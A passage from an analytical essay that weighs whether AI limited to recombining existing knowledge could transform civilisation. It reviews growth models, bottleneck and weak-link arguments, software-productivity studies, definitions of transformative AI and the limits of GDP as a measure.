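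His companion paper, *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), models the whole economy and finds that more capable AI does not always raise growth. AI with a modest range encourages scientists to fill gaps in existing knowledge, which raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. AI with a long range encourages them to do more novel research, further from what is already known. This leaves knowledge sparser and can slow growth despite the AI's direct benefits.

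Human scientists make all the discoveries in both papers. If they stopped, AI could at most perfect the answers in the gaps it can bridge, and then recombination would run out. This result follows from how Gans represents knowledge, as a line on which two known answers help only with the questions between them. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, two ideas can make a third that combines with all the others. The two economists have in effect assumed opposite answers to premise 3, so we can't use either model to determine which is right.

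Experiments can also extend the boundary of knowledge in Gans's model without new concepts, for example by showing what happens at 100 milligrams. An AI system that could run a laboratory might therefore extend that boundary even if it never came up with a new concept.

### Whether AI narrows the search

Recombination could also dry up because researchers who rely on AI stop looking in unusual places. The March 2026 version of *Bridging Distant Ideas* predicted an extreme form of this. In its model, firms choose how distant the ideas they combine should be, and their choice is proportional to

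a^κ × (1 − a)^(1 − κ)

where *a* is the share of research tasks that AI performs and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The distance rises until *a* equals κ and then falls. If κ is 0.6, firms that automate 90 per cent of research choose about 73 per cent of the maximum distance, and those that automate 99 per cent choose about 31 per cent. At full automation the distance is zero.

But the economists built that result into the formula, because the factor (1 − a) is zero once no human tasks remain. They chose this form to reflect concerns that AI works best in fields with plentiful data and that firms using similar AI tools will arrive at the same ideas. A later revision drops the assumed loss of AI power and no longer predicts a collapse, though competition can still reduce the distance at high levels of automation.

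The revision also shows that shorter steps need not mean slower progress. In its main simulation, steps are longest when AI does about 80 per cent of the tasks, but knowledge grows even faster beyond that point because discoveries become more frequent. Under other assumptions, steps are longest at 25 per cent automation, while growth peaks at about 70 per cent and then slows with more automation. These figures illustrate what could happen and are not forecasts.

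Hao and colleagues' study remains the main evidence that AI is already narrowing research. They found a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists working on related problems. The narrowing of topics looks small beside the threefold difference in the number of papers per scientist. If both figures reflected the effect of AI, scientists would be studying a slightly smaller range of topics far more thoroughly, which could suit interpolative innovation well for some time. The harm would come later, if the neglected topics would have opened new fields. Many of the papers in the study predate language models, which can be used on almost any subject with a written literature and may affect the choice of topic differently.

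AI might eventually widen the search again. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that language models make writing and ideas more uniform, because training favours common patterns and people accept fluent answers too readily. But uniform descriptions also travel more easily between fields. Alzheimer's researchers, for example, might notice that a compound suggested to them by AI shares a part with one suggested for cancer. Ghafouri expects diversity to fall first and new combinations to follow, provided people treat AI's output as raw material instead of a finished answer. He offers this as a framework for future research and has not tested it.

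### Whether people would supply the missing concepts

The exhaustion argument is strongest if nobody produces new concepts. But premise 1 concerns only AI systems, and people would presumably keep doing science. If AI took over their routine work, they might have more time to develop new concepts, which AI could then recombine.

If scientists now spend a fifth of their time developing new concepts, AI that took over the rest of their work would give them five times as much time for it. If breakthroughs increased in proportion, scientists would produce a century's worth in twenty years. But any further increase would need more scientists or better ones, because there would be no more time to free. The supply of new concepts would then limit growth in the long run, even if AI could work out the consequences of each one almost immediately.

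AI's routine research might help too. In Kuhn's account, the anomalies that lead scientists to abandon a framework usually turn up during normal science. Li and colleagues describe a case from the study of networks. The standard model implied that hardly any member of a network would have very many connections, and researchers treated the exceptions as outliers. In the late 1990s, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a new model in which such hubs arise because newcomers tend to connect to members that already have many connections. AI that tested existing theories more thoroughly would probably find more anomalies, which people could then try to explain.

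Noticing that an anomaly matters takes experience, however, and scientists get much of that experience from routine work. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after seeing that mould had killed the bacteria on a plate from his routine research. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that AI will interrupt this training. If a machine can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university has a reason to hire fewer students and buy more computing. Output would rise at first, but later fewer people would be able to judge the machine's work or see when a field needs to start again.

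Jeannot also fears that many more incremental results will make paradigm shifts rarer. Paradigm shifts would certainly become a smaller share of all results, as disruptive papers may already have. Their number would fall only if fewer people could produce them or if other scientists failed to notice them among the rest. Jeannot gives reasons to expect both but measures neither. Universities could prevent some of the damage by continuing to train students on problems that a machine could solve more cheaply, as schools still teach arithmetic to children who own calculators.

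## From ideas to output: research, automation and bottlenecks

Premise 4 is that innovations come into use quickly. Like Frey, many economists think that testing, production and other later steps will slow AI's effects substantially. People who expect rapid transformation tend to disagree. But AI could also change the economy without inventing anything, and then it would matter less how quickly inventions come into use.

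### AI that invents and AI that does existing work

An AI system that finds a cheaper catalyst adds to what people know how to make. One that answers a company's customer emails frees someone to do other work, but the only innovations in that case are the system itself and whatever the company changes to use it.

Enough automation of this sort could transform an economy even if it kept making the same products. Countries cannot normally grow very fast just by building more machines, because machines need people to operate them, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI systems and robots could do that work, and could also build more robots and computer chips, the economy could keep reinvesting its output in a larger workforce. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion" in their Forethought paper. Today's robots, whose dexterity they compare to that of an extremely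 drunk person, would have to become far better for this to happen.

AI could therefore transform civilisation without conceptual breakthroughs even if recombination alone were not enough. Evidence that automation will bring very fast growth does not support premises 2 and 3, which are about innovation, and evidence that good ideas are running out does not rule out such growth.

### The value of research and of ordinary work

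In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automation will matter more than research and development (R&D). They reject the view, which they attribute in varying degrees to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that AI will benefit the world largely by speeding up science.

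Their main evidence is the sources of American growth. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year and TFP by about 0.8 per cent. Privately funded R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year. They estimate that public R&D, which has a smaller budget but wider benefits, contributed about the same amount. R&D therefore accounted for half of TFP growth but only about 20 per cent of labour productivity growth. Around half of labour productivity growth came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

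Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises American output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of 1 per cent more R&D. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect firms to use AI mostly for ordinary work, and they think this will eventually make the economy grow perhaps ten times faster than today, or more.

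The 20 per cent figure probably understates what inventions contribute, because they are part of the reason firms buy equipment. In the standard model of long-run growth, if a third of income goes to the owners of capital, each point of TFP growth produces 1.5 points of growth in output per worker once investment has caught up. On that basis, R&D's 0.4 points would account for 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or a little under a third. Erdil and Barnett also consider the more generous assumption that R&D causes all TFP growth. One per cent more R&D would then raise output by about 0.3 per cent, still only half the effect of labour.

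R&D spending is also a poor measure of interpolative innovation. A factory that adapts a rival's layout, or a hospital that borrows a scheduling method from an airline, combines known ideas without a research budget, and AI could help with such improvements too. Growth accounting attributes the benefits to management or the spread of know-how, so the share of growth from interpolative innovation may be well above R&D's share, though nobody appears to have measured it.

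Erdil and Barnett's second argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and writing grant applications. They judge that reasoning alone is enough for six of the tasks, but for only one of the five most important. To do all 14, an AI system would need to operate equipment, work with people and manage long projects. They argue that by the time AI could do this, it would already have taken over many routine jobs.

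That argument concerns full automation, and a system that does six of a scientist's 14 tasks could still make the scientist much more productive. Mistakes also matter less in research than in many other jobs. A system that has one brilliant idea for every nine bad ones could be useful in a laboratory long before it was reliable enough to perform surgery. AI research in particular might be automated early, because its experiments run on computers, its researchers are expensive to employ and few regulations restrict it.

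Erdil and Barnett reply that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. If AI systems greatly increased the supply of ideas, researchers would soon lack the computers to test them. How soon depends on how far better ideas can make up for limited computing power, and Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of this for AI research. They calculate that if this substitution were as hard as replacing workers with machines in American manufacturing, any self-sustaining acceleration would stop before software had become ten times more efficient.

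Even if they are right about output, R&D could matter more for civilisation than for national income. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to measured output, and a small advance in weapons could change the balance of power between countries.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse put much more weight on research. The argument in the Forethought paper goes as follows:

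1. The amount of research that AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. Within two decades, AI systems will probably be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, and as much of it in total as human researchers do.
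3. Total research effort will then grow at something like AI's rate. In a cautious scenario it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.
4. A century's worth of technological progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. This figure allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work.

Physical experiments could slow this down, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. The cautious scenario still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000.

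The gain in output depends heavily on how strongly R&D affects it. If 1 per cent more R&D raises output by 0.12 per cent, as Epoch AI's figures imply, then 600 times as much R&D would eventually a little more than double output. If the effect is 0.3 per cent, output would rise nearly sevenfold, about as much as in a century of growth at 2 per cent a year. Both results are rough because they apply a relationship estimated from small changes to an enormous change.

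MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to the objection that experiments will slow research much more than they assume. First, progress could be slow in drug development or particle physics but still very fast on average if mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology advanced rapidly. Second, AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing each experiment and analysing its results. Third, AI systems could have advantages that people lack, such as expertise in many fields at once.

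The reply about averages works only because "technological progress" is defined very broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. A century of progress in mathematics would count towards the average even if no factory or hospital used it. To judge whether life would change as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, we need to know which fields advance and whether other fields depend on them.

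The argument's second step also assumes that AI can originate concepts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason in principle why AI could not match Einstein's insight. In their model, research effort is a single quantity, so an hour spent varying known catalysts counts as much as an hour spent on the foundations of physics.

The argument can be restated for AI that only recombines existing knowledge. Such a system might bring forward products that existing science already allows, such as better batteries, crops and drugs. But the science of 1925 did not allow some of the technologies developed since. Engineers could not have designed a nuclear reactor by varying steam engines, because physicists had not yet discovered the neutron. The restated argument therefore depends on premise 3 in a way that the original does not.

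### How much faster a project can go

Amdahl's Law, the rule from computing that Clark applies to the economy, gives the gain when AI speeds up only one stage of a project. Suppose coming up with ideas takes a share *p* of the total time and AI reduces that time to nothing. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − p)

| Share of time spent on ideas | How much faster the whole project goes | Length of a ten-year project |
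|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 8 years |
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 80% | 5 times | 2 years |
| 95% | 20 times | 6 months |

The same AI system could therefore transform software or mathematics and barely shorten the development of a drug.

But this formula describes only how long one project takes. If AI chose better drug candidates, the same number of trials would yield more drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Society can also run more trials at once if it is willing to pay for them. A ten-year trial delays the first benefits by ten years but need not limit how large they eventually become. Such bottlenecks therefore weaken the claim that change will be fast more than the claim that it will be large.

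### The weak-link model

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. They treat output as the result of many essential tasks, so the weakest links limit production.

The most important number in their model is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the frames and wheels of bicycles, and extra wheels are useless without extra frames. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra wheels help a little, but even an infinite number would produce only a limited gain. If σ is 1 or more, doing a single task infinitely well would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

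Suppose AI does some group of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of all costs. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so doing all of it infinitely well would add less than 1 per cent to output. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Doing that infinitely well would add only about 18 per cent.

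This result assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who did the cognitive work do not move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved and were as productive as the people already doing those tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and the gain about 78 per cent. The table compares results under the two assumptions for other values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain if displaced workers produce nothing else | Gain if they all move to the remaining tasks |
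|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The true figure would probably lie between the two columns, since an accountant can't immediately become an equally good electrician. When σ is 0 and everyone moves, the gain is the same as in the formula for a single project.

These are one-off gains from automating a fixed set of tasks. The long-run outcome depends on whether any tasks still require people. If machines did 95 per cent of tasks infinitely well and people always had to do the rest, output would be about 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. Their examples of these tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

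They also simulate growth over time, in a model where automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. The results vary enormously with how fast machines improve:

- If machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
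- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

Income cannot be infinite, so the second result means only that growth in the model accelerates until the model no longer describes a possible economy.

The simulations rest on uncertain estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, a step they call "heroic", and it gave about a third in 1950 and about four-fifths recently. From these estimates they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

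The published forecasts have also changed considerably. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay from early March, quotes an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti added or revised scenarios later that month. By July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reported that growth in their fastest scenario reached 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider possible.

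*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes choosing what to work on as one of the weak links in research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI systems remain poor at asking questions, as some mathematicians think they are now, this task could hold back research even after machines have taken over all the others. Although it would be a small part of researchers' work, weak-link models imply that even a small task can greatly limit total output.

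Inventions can also remove a weak link instead of speeding it up. Herbicides allowed many farmers to stop ploughing. Jones and Tonetti treat a new method like this as a better way of doing an old task, and say that adding new kinds of products to the model leads to many of the same predictions. So if AI could find ways around the tasks that only people can do, recombination would help remove its own bottlenecks. The model cannot determine how many of those tasks can be avoided.

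### Low estimates based on current tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a much smaller effect than even the slower of these simulations might suggest. Jones and Tonetti report his 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, which would leave TFP less than 1 per cent higher after ten years than without AI.

Acemoglu, like Arnon, adds up savings on individual tasks across the economy. The total depends mainly on how much work AI takes over within the decade and how much it saves on that work. The estimate is low whenever AI affects only a small part of the economy, however well it performs there.

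Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. Even at that rate, TFP would rise by only about 7 per cent in ten years. Both estimates cover a single decade, so neither rules out a much larger effect later. Like Arnon's estimate, they add up savings on existing tasks and so leave out inventions.

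### Checking what AI produces

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the frontier of knowledge will advance "simply because recombination approaches a marginal cost of zero". Innovation often comes from carrying ideas between distant fields, and a system trained on most of what people have written can find connections that no person or organisation has time to notice. They expect such systems to transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months.

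Catalini and his co-authors accept that, as in Weitzman's model, the limit then becomes finding out which combinations are useful. People have only so many hours to check AI systems' work, so the cost of checking falls much more slowly than the cost of producing. They believe this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of computer code were the first AI products to succeed, since a user can judge the result in seconds.

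Catalini and colleagues expect three further problems. Firms that automate junior jobs will train fewer of the experts they need to check AI output. Experts who write down what they know will help train their own replacements. And competition will push firms to use AI output that nobody has checked, which could raise measured production while errors accumulate unseen. They doubt that AI can simply check AI, because similar systems may miss the same errors.

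However, human checking matters more in some fields than in others. Lean checks proofs using fixed logical rules, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. A chemist can measure whether a catalyst works without understanding how an AI system found it. Human judgement is much harder to replace when the result is a legal argument, a treatment plan or a new research programme. The paper also mainly presents a theoretical model, so its claims about how quickly the economy will change need separate evidence.

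### Evidence from software development

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks so far, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The target was the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the product.

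The company reached the target after ten months. Developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI use raised each developer's output by about 46 per cent. The gain was about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted the tools, and it grew with use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

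Review became the bottleneck. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. It coped by reviewing less thoroughly and by using AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with comments written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

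This looks like the unchecked use of AI that Catalini and colleagues warn about, but the study found no obvious signs of damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and the company still merged most of them. Either people had been reviewing more than they needed to, or the harm takes longer to show up than the study lasted. The study could not measure security problems, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain.

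The company is also an unusually favourable case because it paid for as much AI use as its developers wanted and much of its code was recent. AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and most large banks, hospitals and governments depend on old software. More pull requests do not necessarily make a better product, although the added ones were larger than before and included many new features and bug fixes.

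*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the effect of AI tools from writing code to releasing software. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier. With all the AI tools studied, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, developers made 180 per cent more *commits*, which are small recorded changes to a program. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

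From this decline, Demirer and his co-authors estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Their estimate comes from observed behaviour and is close to the value of 0.3 in the weak-link model. But it describes software while companies were still working out how to use the tools. As they reorganise, AI may become easier to substitute for people at the later stages.

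The drop from 180 to 30 per cent also exaggerates the bottleneck somewhat. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, explains that the researchers did not estimate how fully autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents cannot publish software themselves. Without those agents, the gain in commits was 140 per cent. AI tools may also split work into more commits or write longer code for the same feature, and one release can contain many more improvements than another. Even so, the gap is large enough that something other than writing code must be limiting the amount of software that developers release. According to Eastwood, Demirer attributes this partly to technical work that AI still does badly and partly to ways of working that companies designed before they had AI.

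Another limit is how much people use new software once it is released. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all in SourceForge, an older site for downloading programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attract almost no users. The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may not be finding them. People may also already have most of the apps they want and no time to use more.

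That last possibility would be a particular problem for interpolative innovation. If AI makes it cheap to produce slight variations on existing products, many of them may compete for the same customers, and the number of products will be a poor guide to their value. Demand is less likely to be an obstacle for a better battery or a cure for a common disease, since people already want those. Releasing an app is faster and cheaper than building a factory, so bottlenecks could be tighter in physical industries than in software.

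### Adoption by firms

Many firms outside software have not yet got far enough with AI for review or demand to hold them back. The Census Bureau's adoption figure of about 17 per cent suggests that adoption is still a bottleneck, at least for smaller firms. The share that have reorganised their work around AI must be smaller still.

Slow adoption limits the automation of existing work more than it limits invention. A law firm has to use AI itself to save on paperwork, but a farmer can plant a seed variety that AI helped to breed without using AI, and a patient can take a drug without knowing how it was discovered. A few hundred laboratories and companies that used AI well could supply inventions to the whole world. Those inventions would still have to be tested, produced and sold, but most firms would not have to adopt AI first.

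## What counts as transforming civilisation

Even if AI-assisted inventions reach farms, hospitals and factories quickly, premise 5 holds only if the resulting change is large enough to count as transforming civilisation. Economists and AI researchers use very different thresholds for this.

### Definitions of transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed an influential definition in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

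- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016, at a similar cost to employing people.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself.

None of these explicitly requires new concepts. AI could meet the first condition by developing a technology that existing science allows, and the second by automating existing work without inventing anything. Karnofsky's definition also includes AI that speeds up a few important areas of science but is limited elsewhere. But the second condition describes what AI could do, so AI could meet it before changing anyone's life.

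People often underestimate how large a change Karnofsky meant. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The rise that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than any change around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the later "industrial revolutions" associated with electricity and computers. AI that changed the world only as much as computers did would therefore fall well short of Karnofsky's definition.

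*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels of transformation rather than a single threshold. All three require *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that no group could undo, however motivated and well resourced.

| Level | What must change | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
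| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, by enough to radically alter measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Irreversibility on its own is a weak requirement. The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted since the 1870s because so many people and products depend on it, but it hardly changed civilisation. The other definition in *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* requires significant, irreversible changes that affect all of society, and electricity would meet it.

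Radical change seems to have come from clusters of technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused it alone. They suggest that AI could be unusual because it is a method that produces such a cluster. If so, thousands of modest inventions in different fields could matter more than one brilliant invention.

### Besiroglu and Clancy on explosive growth

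A growth threshold replaces these judgements with a number. In their 2023 debate *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu call growth explosive if it is at least ten times the average of the past century for at least a decade. For income per person, that means about 20 per cent a year instead of 2. Ten years at 20 per cent would multiply income by 6.2, an increase that takes about 92 years at 2 per cent.

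Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, thought there was a 65 per cent chance of this once AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Both assumed AI that could run companies, design experiments and do original philosophy, so neither figure applies directly to AI that cannot come up with new concepts.

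Besiroglu starts from the idea that doubling both workers and machines could double output, by duplicating every factory. More people also have more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output would more than double. In the distant past, greater output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas, and growth accelerated. Human reproduction now limits this process, but AI workers could multiply as fast as society builds chips. Besiroglu thinks electricity and computers did not accelerate growth in this way because they replaced only some of what workers do.

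Clancy replied with a model in which inventing something requires completing every one of many tasks. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year, and the displaced people move to the tasks that remain. Each remaining task then gets about 1 per cent more workers. If invention also becomes 1 per cent harder each year, the two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 per cent while machines do more of the work each year. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

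Besiroglu thought output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. The size of the gain depends heavily on how easily AI's work can make up for a shortage of human work (the elasticity of substitution). In the weak-link model, if the automated tasks account for three-quarters of costs and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most about sevenfold with an elasticity of 0.3. A hundredfold gain requires an elasticity of about 0.7.

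Clancy also expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, many professions require a licence, and audiences still pay to see people perform live. Besiroglu answered that researchers could often save time by running experiments in parallel, such as launching a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, but Clancy found such answers speculative.

They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Besiroglu relied on growth theory and on earlier accelerations, such as the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. Clancy doubted that economic models could predict such a large break from past experience, and gave more weight to a century in which American growth stayed near 2 per cent despite electricity, modern chemistry and computers. By the end, Besiroglu considered anything from 25 to 75 per cent a reasonable estimate.

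Neither seems to have changed his mind much since. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Clancy was still sceptical that AGI would cause explosive growth. In 2025 Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, which suggests he still expects automation on a very large scale.

### Why output is an imperfect measure

Statisticians calculate the growth of real gross domestic product (GDP), a country's output adjusted for inflation, by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If food accounts for 20 per cent of spending and its quantity grows by 1 per cent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

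This can make an improvement look like a slowdown. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 per cent a year. Musicians then invent the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well, but once they spend half their money on music, real GDP grows by only 3 per cent a year. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls below the level it would have reached without them, even though people have just as much food.

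Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP is "not a quantity". Two countries could start and end identical, with the same goods and the same tastes, but record different growth because they invented things in a different order. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists also use quantities that depend on the path taken, such as work. That is a fair objection to the wording, but real GDP still cannot measure how prosperous a society is. The path would stop affecting measured growth only if everyone had the same unchanging tastes and divided their spending the same way whether rich or poor.

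GDP can also explode without making people as prosperous as one would expect. An empire that consumed nothing but horses could have infinitely many of them, and so infinite GDP, yet its people might prefer an ordinary modern life. Conversely, Trammell describes a model, loosely based on books, in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited but growth never accelerates, because people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. This matters for interpolative innovation, which could produce many new varieties of goods.

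New goods are hard to value even without this problem, especially when they are free. The GDP-B project values products such as free apps by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Rapid improvements in quality are also hard to value. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports that American computing capacity for AI has been growing by more than 200 per cent a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. GDP records the spending, which grows much more slowly. But a model that is ten times as capable need not be worth ten times as much to its users.

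Some important changes hardly appear in GDP. Nuclear weapons altered relations between the great powers while accounting for a tiny share of world output. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and its eradication did far more for human survival than for income per person. A 1 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophic war would have little effect on GDP until the war happened.

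Ordinary growth figures are still not evidence of a hidden transformation. Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that most economic data look normal and that people working in AI find this impossible to reconcile with what the technology can do. A large change may be missing from the statistics, or it may not have happened yet. Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well across countries and within one country over time. He also thinks there is about an even chance that GDP growth will eventually peak at more than ten times today's rate.

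### The size of a change and the novelty of its idea

An invention can change a great deal without containing a new concept. The table classifies five inventions by the working definition of interpolative innovation and by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels. The assigned levels are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Invention | Conceptual novelty | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Container shipping | Interpolative | Narrow: trade and the location of factories |
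| Contraceptive pill | Interpolative | Narrow to broad: family size, women's education and careers |
| Synthetic fertiliser | Interpolative | Broad: food for nearly half the world's people |
| Transistor | Interpolative, but relied on quantum theory | Broad: computing and communication |
| Satellite navigation | Interpolative, but relied on atomic clocks | Narrow to broad: transport, warfare and timekeeping |

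Synthetic fertiliser is the clearest case. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of nitrogen for growing wheat and urged chemists to find a way to take it from the air. Fritz Haber did so in 1909 by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst, and Carl Bosch had a factory running by 1913. Chemists had already stated the problem, knew what would solve it and kept the same concepts afterwards.

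The transistor recombined existing knowledge, but this was possible only because of a conceptual breakthrough a generation earlier. Engineers at Bell Labs already wanted a solid replacement for fragile vacuum tubes, and by 1947 physicists had a theory of how electrons move through crystals.

A great conceptual advance can also have little practical effect for a long time. General relativity had almost no everyday use until satellite navigation, whose designers had to allow for clocks in orbit running faster than clocks on the ground. Even then, engineers could probably have measured the difference and corrected for it without the theory.

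These five are famous successes, so they show only that size and novelty can come apart, and say nothing about how often they do.

### Life without new concepts after 1900

Suppose no fundamental concept had appeared after 1900, but people had kept combining and extending what they knew. They would have had electromagnetism, thermodynamics, organic chemistry, evolution and the germ theory of disease.

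Much of modern life would probably still exist. Electric power, telephones, cars and cinema were already in use. Aeroplanes, refrigerators, washing machines, broadcast radio, container ships and synthetic fertiliser needed no new fundamental concept, and neither did clean water or many vaccines. Antibiotics would probably exist too, since doctors knew that bacteria caused disease and wanted drugs that would kill them without harming the patient. American life expectancy rose from 47 to 68 years between 1900 and 1950, mainly because fewer people died of infections.

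Computers are a harder case. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and engineers built some of the first working computers from telephone relays and vacuum tubes. Without quantum theory, they might still have found a crude transistor by trial and error, because Ferdinand Braun had noticed in 1874 that some crystals conduct electricity better in one direction than the other. But they seem much less likely to have put billions of transistors on a chip. Smartphones, language models, lasers, nuclear weapons and gene editing would then probably not exist.

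The result might resemble a rich country in the 1950s, with cheaper goods and better versions of its machines. Someone from 1900 would surely have called that a transformation. But 1900 was a favourable time to stop developing new concepts, because engineers and doctors had only begun to use electricity and germ theory. AI could repeat this only if today's concepts had as many unused applications, which is premise 3.

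### More of the same, or a different kind of change

Sceptics can grant that AI might speed up recombination and still deny that this would transform civilisation. Suppose AI compressed ninety years of improvements in batteries, crops and drugs into ten, and growth then returned to 2 per cent. If people would have made all these improvements anyway, AI would only have put technology about eighty years ahead of schedule. Modern economies already improve products continually, and on this view AI would do the same thing faster.

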